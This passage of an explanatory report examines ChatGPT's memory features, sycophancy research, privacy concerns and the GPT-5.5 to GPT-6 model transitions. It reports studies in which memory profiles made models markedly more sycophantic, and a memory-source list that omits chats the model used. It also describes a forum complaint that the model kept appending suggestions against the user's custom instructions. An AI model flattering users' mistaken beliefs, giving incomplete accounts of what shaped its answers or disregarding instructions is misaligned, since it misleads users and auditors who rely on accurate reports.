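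Condensed memories also seem riskier than the conversations they came from. Bensal and colleagues found this with GPT-5.2. In Jain's experiment, full conversation histories increased sycophancy by only 12, 2 and 4 percentage points for the three models that memory profiles had affected most. Wang's team scored GPT-5.4's resistance to sycophancy at 76.2 out of 100 without personal information, 72.9 with retrieved conversations and 10.3 with a profile. Llama 4 Scout is one of the exceptions, as it became more sycophantic with full histories but not with profiles.

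Bensal and colleagues think condensing conversations into notes is harmful because it often keeps what the user said and drops the assistant's correction. A conversation in which ChatGPT explained why antibiotics don't work on colds could become a note that the user takes antibiotics for colds. When the simulated users accepted the correction, the rate of sycophantic answers on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When users had been right from the start, the models used memories of what they said to correct many of their own mistakes, including 72% to 87% of those on moral questions. Memory seems to reinforce whatever the user believes, so its effect on accuracy depends on whether the user is right.

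This matters for ChatGPT because it uses both condensed notes and searches of past chats, and OpenAI's June update made it rely more on the notes. The notes would probably be safer if they recorded ChatGPT's corrections as well as users' claims. Users can help by telling ChatGPT when they change their minds.

### What users can see and correct

Memory sources are supposed to help users catch such problems, but OpenAI warned that they may not list every past chat used in an answer. For example, ChatGPT might draw on five past chats to plan a parent's week of family dinners but list only two.

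| Past chat | Effect on the plan | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter's peanut allergy | No peanuts | Yes |
| New pressure cooker | Three stews | Yes |
| Weekly food budget of $100 | Cheap ingredients | No |
| Vegetarian guests last spring | No meat | No |
| Grandfather's low-salt diet | Hardly any salt | No |

The family eats meat, and the grandfather lives elsewhere. The parent can open the two listed chats and mark them as not relevant or delete them, but neither chat caused the mistakes. Deleting the chat about the allergy would make the next plan more dangerous.

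The parent can fix this plan by replying that the family eats meat. Preventing the same mistake next time is harder. They could correct the memory summary if it describes the family as vegetarian, or search their history for the chat about the guests. If they find it, they can't remove just the misleading part, only the whole conversation, including any recipes they wanted to keep.

They may never notice the missing salt. A complete list would have helped most here, because an unexpected chat about the grandfather would have alerted the parent to a problem that wasn't apparent from the plan. Turning off the use of past chats would solve both problems, but ChatGPT might then fail to account for the allergy.

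Even if a complete list showed that a chat about a user's age influenced some career advice, it wouldn't show which careers the model left out as a result. And few people would read a list of 40 chats. A short list with an option to see the rest would suit both casual users and those trying to trace a mistake.

Jain and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should show which remembered details it used in each response and let users adjust how much it personalizes. ChatGPT's memory sources partly meet the first suggestion. The second would give the parent an option between using every past chat and using none.

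### The objection from businesses

VentureBeat raised a different problem, that memory sources may conflict with records companies already keep. Many companies log which documents their AI systems retrieve so that staff can trace a bad answer to its source. Memory sources add a second record, which VentureBeat describes as the model's own report of the context it used. If the log shows that the system retrieved the current version of a contract, but ChatGPT lists only an old chat about a previous version, staff have to decide which record to trust. VentureBeat advised companies to make that decision in advance and to consider whether employees should see memory sources at all.

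Malcolm Harkins, chief trust and security officer at the AI security company HiddenLayer, told VentureBeat that memory sources looked like "a pragmatic middle ground". For companies, he called the feature "directionally useful but insufficient on its own" and said its value would depend on how well it worked with a company's security, access controls and audit systems.

OpenAI presented memory sources as a way to make personalization easier to understand, and promised a fuller list. That is reasonable for a user who wonders why ChatGPT mentioned their climbing, but it doesn't help a company that has to establish exactly what information led to a decision. Because the list is incomplete, an auditor can't conclude that ChatGPT didn't use a source just because it isn't listed.

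The conflict VentureBeat described was mostly hypothetical at launch, because OpenAI initially offered memory sources only on consumer plans, and companies that build their own systems through the API don't use ChatGPT's memory. It is more plausible at a business whose employees use ChatGPT with company apps connected. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether the model generates the list of memory sources or software records what it retrieves. Software could accurately record what the model received, but not how much each item affected the answer.

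### Privacy

Axios pointed out that connecting a chatbot to outside services puts more of a user's personal or work information at risk, and that AI companies may store prompts, depending on the service and its settings. It added that some people don't want a chatbot with persistent memory, and questioned whether the new controls would be enough for those who want personalized answers "without feeling watched".

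Gmail raises the hardest privacy questions because an inbox is full of other people's information. A friend who emails someone about a diagnosis, or a colleague who mentions their salary, hasn't agreed to let ChatGPT read it. Neither can see the recipient's memory sources or disconnect the recipient's account. Inbox owners also forget some of what their inboxes contain, so they can't easily judge what they are sharing when they connect Gmail.

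People also have limited awareness of what ChatGPT keeps from their own chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT data donated by 80 people, found that users had asked for only 4.1% of the memories ChatGPT saved. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a study of the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of memories without an explicit request. Both results concern the older saved memories and are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later description of that system as relying mostly on strong cues such as "remember". However, Zaman and Hoque identified requests by looking for such words, so they could have missed requests phrased differently.

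Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21% of the 179,057 conversations they analysed, though the exact percentage is uncertain because they used a language model to classify the conversations. They also found that ChatGPT sometimes turned a passing symptom into a lasting description of the user's health. This is a problem for both accuracy and privacy, because a note that someone has depression may be wrong and reveals more than an old chat about a bad week.

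Memory may also encourage people to reveal more. In the Google DeepMind trial, the amount of personal information in participants' messages grew faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. The difference was small, and the average over the whole trial was not significantly higher than without memory. Participants didn't report disclosing more, so they may not have noticed any increase. They also didn't find the chatbot with memory any creepier, which suggests that unease is not a reliable guide to how much people share.

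Users in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* relied on this right to collect its data. The exports it studied included saved memories and the messages that triggered them. Such an export can show a user much more of what ChatGPT has stored than the list under a single answer, but it takes more effort to read and doesn't show which items influenced which answers.

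Several of these risks depend on the user's settings. Users can leave Gmail disconnected or make ChatGPT ask before each time it uses Gmail. They can also stop ChatGPT from using past chats to personalize its answers, and stop OpenAI from using their chats to improve its models. The friend who wrote about a diagnosis can't change any of these settings, because only the person who received the email controls them.

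None of these settings removes the stored chats, which anyone who gains access to the account can read. Users have to delete the chats to reduce that risk.

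## How OpenAI revised the model's style and then replaced it

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model for about three months, and OpenAI revised its style twice in that time. The revisions are good evidence of what the company thought it had got wrong.

### Fewer bullet points

OpenAI first updated the model on 28 May, 23 days after launching it as concise. In its release notes, OpenAI promised answers that would be easier to read, sound more natural in casual conversation and be "better paced" when people wanted practical help. It also said that fewer answers would be too long or full of bullet points. In an X post quoted by Thurrott, Michelle Pokras, a research lead at OpenAI, wrote that the previous version was "too bullet pilled", meaning that it used too many bullet points. She said the new version was also better on sycophancy, factual accuracy and multilingual performance, but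 gave no figures. The release notes don't mention these three improvements.

OpenAI criticized the model more harshly than its first reviewers had. The reviewers had tried it for about a day and were comparing it with GPT-5.3 Instant, which used even more formatting. OpenAI could draw on three weeks of use by hundreds of millions of people.

The company didn't explain what "better paced" meant. It may have meant, for example, that the model would tell someone fixing a dripping tap how to shut off the water before describing six possible faults.

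With the same update, OpenAI removed canvas from both GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. The Decoder described canvas as a side panel that sometimes opened when a user edited text or previewed code. ChatGPT now put drafts and code in special blocks within the conversation, though paying users could still open canvas through older models for a while. On 8 June, OpenAI gave the writing blocks a full-screen editor on the web, with downloads and a table of contents for long documents. This restored much of what people had used canvas for.

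### "More fun to talk to"

OpenAI released the next version on 24 June. It reached paying users first and free users within a day, according to Gangwar. The slogan was "more fun to talk to", but in the release notes OpenAI mostly promised to make the model more useful to people who are making a decision, asking for advice, planning, researching options or shopping.

Several of the changes match users' complaints in the forum thread about older models. Most of those posts are undated, so some may have come after the update.

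| Complaint | Change OpenAI announced in June |
|---|---|
| The model focused on the most obvious detail and missed the larger idea | Better at identifying the goal behind a question and carrying context across turns |
| Brainstorming felt like talking to a wall | Adapts when the user clarifies or pushes back, instead of repeating its approach |
| Answers followed a predictable pattern | Less templated formatting and more creativity, but no mention of repeated phrases |
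| The model hedged and recast observations as feelings | None |

OpenAI also said the model would follow complex instructions more reliably. If someone asks for a quiet hotel near the station that takes dogs and costs under $150, the answer should cover all four conditions and explain why the recommended hotel fits. For shopping and local businesses, the model would make better use of the user's location and combine product recommendations, business information and images more coherently.

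These changes could make answers longer, since explaining a recommendation takes more words than making one. OpenAI promised "better restraint" in June but, unlike in May, did not promise shorter answers. Neither update's release notes included test results.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he liked the new version's "vibes", and replies to his post were split. Neither is good evidence of what ordinary users thought, because Altman was praising his own company's product and people who reply to such posts tend to have strong opinions.

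### Three versions under one name

In its report on the June update, 9to5Mac listed three successive versions of the model, all called GPT-5.5 Instant: the original, one with fewer bullet points, and one that was supposed to be more fun.

Some outside sites tried to distinguish between the versions. Opper's *GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026)*, a page in a directory of AI models, gives the June version its own benchmark scores, including 82% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. It dates the release 51 days after "GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026)", which must be the launch version, so the 28 May version seems to have no separate entry. The benchmarks cover coding, office work and science, and measure little of the conversational style that OpenAI had changed.

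The table shows how long each version was the default, counting to 6 August, and which evidence describes it.

| Version | Days as default | Evidence about it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | 23 | OpenAI's system card, the launch reviews and Arena's first ranks |
| 28 May | 27 | Pokras's remarks and one forum user's view that it was slightly worse |
| 24 June | 43 | Opper's scores and the replies to Altman |

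Most of the detailed evidence therefore describes a version that accounted for only a quarter of the model's time as the default. A glowing review from 6 May and an angry post from July are about different versions, so the contrast between them may not mean that people disagree about the model.

Test results have the same problem. In its system card, OpenAI calls the model "gpt-5.5-instant", without a date. The 28 May update also applied to the API, so a researcher who ran the same test through "chat-latest" a few days before and after it could get different results. If Pokras was right about factual accuracy, the model later became more accurate than OpenAI's launch figures show. Anyone comparing results needs the date of each test as well as the model's name.

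### GPT-5.6 takes over

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, to paying users on 9 July. Three days later, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) noted that Free and Go users still had the older default in regular chats. On 6 August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a version of Sol tuned for everyday conversation. The company said GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the family, would become the default for Free and Go users that week.

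The Decoder objected that free users were getting more chats but a weaker model. Luna was weaker than Sol, but probably more accurate than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. OpenAI found that on prompts about finance, medicine and law, Luna gave answers with at least one factual error about 62% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did, and Sol gave them 68% less often.

Shorter answers may account for some of that gain, because this measure counts answers with at least one error, and a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain one. OpenAI didn't say how long the answers were.

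The August release also made Instant a setting instead of a separate model. For Plus and Pro subscribers, Sol now gave both quick answers and slower, more carefully reasoned ones, and a slider controlled how much reasoning it did. OpenAI wanted people who moved the slider up to feel that the same model was taking more time, without a sudden change of tone. The Decoder doubted that more controls would help, since users had largely ignored the old model switcher.

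### The bike ride

In August, OpenAI compared its new model with the wordier GPT-5.5 Instant, just as it had compared GPT-5.5 Instant with the wordier GPT-5.3 Instant in May. In one example, a user in San Francisco asks whether they can bike from the Mission to Ocean Beach after work "without getting soaked", then adds that they are leaving around 5:30.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
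| Words in first answer | 177 | 70 |
| Words in second answer | 166 | 50 |
| Bullet points in both answers | 9 | 0 |
| Offers of further help | 0 | 1 |

Sol's two answers are 65% shorter in total than GPT-5.5 Instant's, though Sol also displays a weather widget. Both models say early on that the user should stay dry. GPT-5.5 Instant then goes through rain, wind and temperature, and does so again when the user gives a departure time. OpenAI had said in June that the model was better at carrying context and adapting to new details. OpenAI didn't say which version wrote these answers, but if it was the June version, the model still wrote long, bulleted answers after two rounds of revision.

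The short answer omits GPT-5.5 Instant's warning that fog and sea spray could leave the rider damp, which is directly relevant to the question. It also omits an official warning about high surf and rip currents, which GPT-5.5 Instant mentions in case the user plans to stay on the beach. Most cyclists wouldn't need the surf warning, but someone thinking of swimming might.

Sol's first answer ends by offering to watch the forecast and alert the user if rain appears, followed by "Want me to?" The offer and question take up 20 of the answer's 70 words. In March, OpenAI had tried to reduce closing lines beginning "If you want…", and in May it had promised fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. This offer is more useful than most, because the user may not know that ChatGPT can monitor a forecast. But OpenAI chose the answer to illustrate a more focused style, so it evidently did not consider such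 endings clutter.

### Unwanted suggestions

In *Serious Report*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a high school teacher on the Plus plan complained that a large share of GPT-5.6's answers ended with two or three suggestions for what to do next. The teacher already had a method for planning lessons, and the suggestions led away from it. They also turned remarks made in casual conversation into tasks.

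The teacher had rewritten their custom instructions several times to forbid the suggestions, without success. When they asked ChatGPT how to stop them, it ended its answer with another suggestion. The teacher asked OpenAI for a switch to turn the suggestions off completely.

The problem may have started before GPT-5.6. Another user had noticed it after ChatGPT apparently moved them to 5.5, and the teacher replied that they had seen it in both versions. Neither specified whether "5.5" meant Instant or Thinking. The teacher had also seen "Explore further" options under memory summaries, which are not chat replies. Some of the suggestions may therefore have come from the software around the model, and custom instructions might not stop those.

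In the thread, a long-time forum member thought that ChatGPT's memory of preferences or past chats might be influencing the answers, and suggested trying the same prompt in a temporary chat. The teacher didn't report trying this, but said they had already adjusted the relevant settings and the problem had only got worse.

The same teacher also disliked how short some answers had become. After ChatGPT made an image or processed a document, its replies turned brisk and "tool-like", which broke the tone of the conversation. The teacher thought OpenAI should have cut the suggestions instead of the friendly wording.

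### GPT-6 and the end of GPT-5.5 Instant

On 7 October, OpenAI began moving Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users to GPT-6 Sol, and said that Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna from the next day. In late October, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still described GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming the default model" for Free and Go, with GPT-6 the default only for paying users. The page was probably out of date, because on 29 October OpenAI announced an update to GPT-6 for Free and Go users.

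GPT-6 brought back visual variety in another form, an "Intelligent UI" that can add diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and working calculators to an answer when the model judges that they would help. People who prefer plain text can turn off "Layout and visuals" on the web, though some visual elements may remain. GPT-6 can also start answering before it has finished thinking, then add more. That saves time if the first part is right, but a reader who leaves early could miss a correction, as could happen with GPT-5.5 Instant's answer to the algebra question.

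OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces OpenAI's notices. The notice doesn't name Instant separately, but the October help page no longer lists Instant, so it has almost certainly gone from ChatGPT too. The retirement did not affect API access.

OpenAI had said in June that models would generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor's release. GPT-5.5 stayed for 97 days after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 69 days after OpenAI replaced Instant as the default. Users who disliked the new default therefore had less time to adjust than the rule seems to provide, if they could still select the old model at all.

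The 29 October update made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for Free and Go users and for people who weren't signed in. On Plus and Pro, it changed only the fallback model that takes over when users reach their message limits. Three weeks after launching a new default model, OpenAI was again correcting the length of its answers. On the same day, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, and added guidance on memory and personalization.

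In late November, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation (Europa Press, *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas*, 2026) and set 23 December as the target date for retiring GPT-5.6 Sol from regular chats. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that users who had come to like GPT-5.6 considered GPT-6.2 inferior, and quoted the reaction "this is painful".
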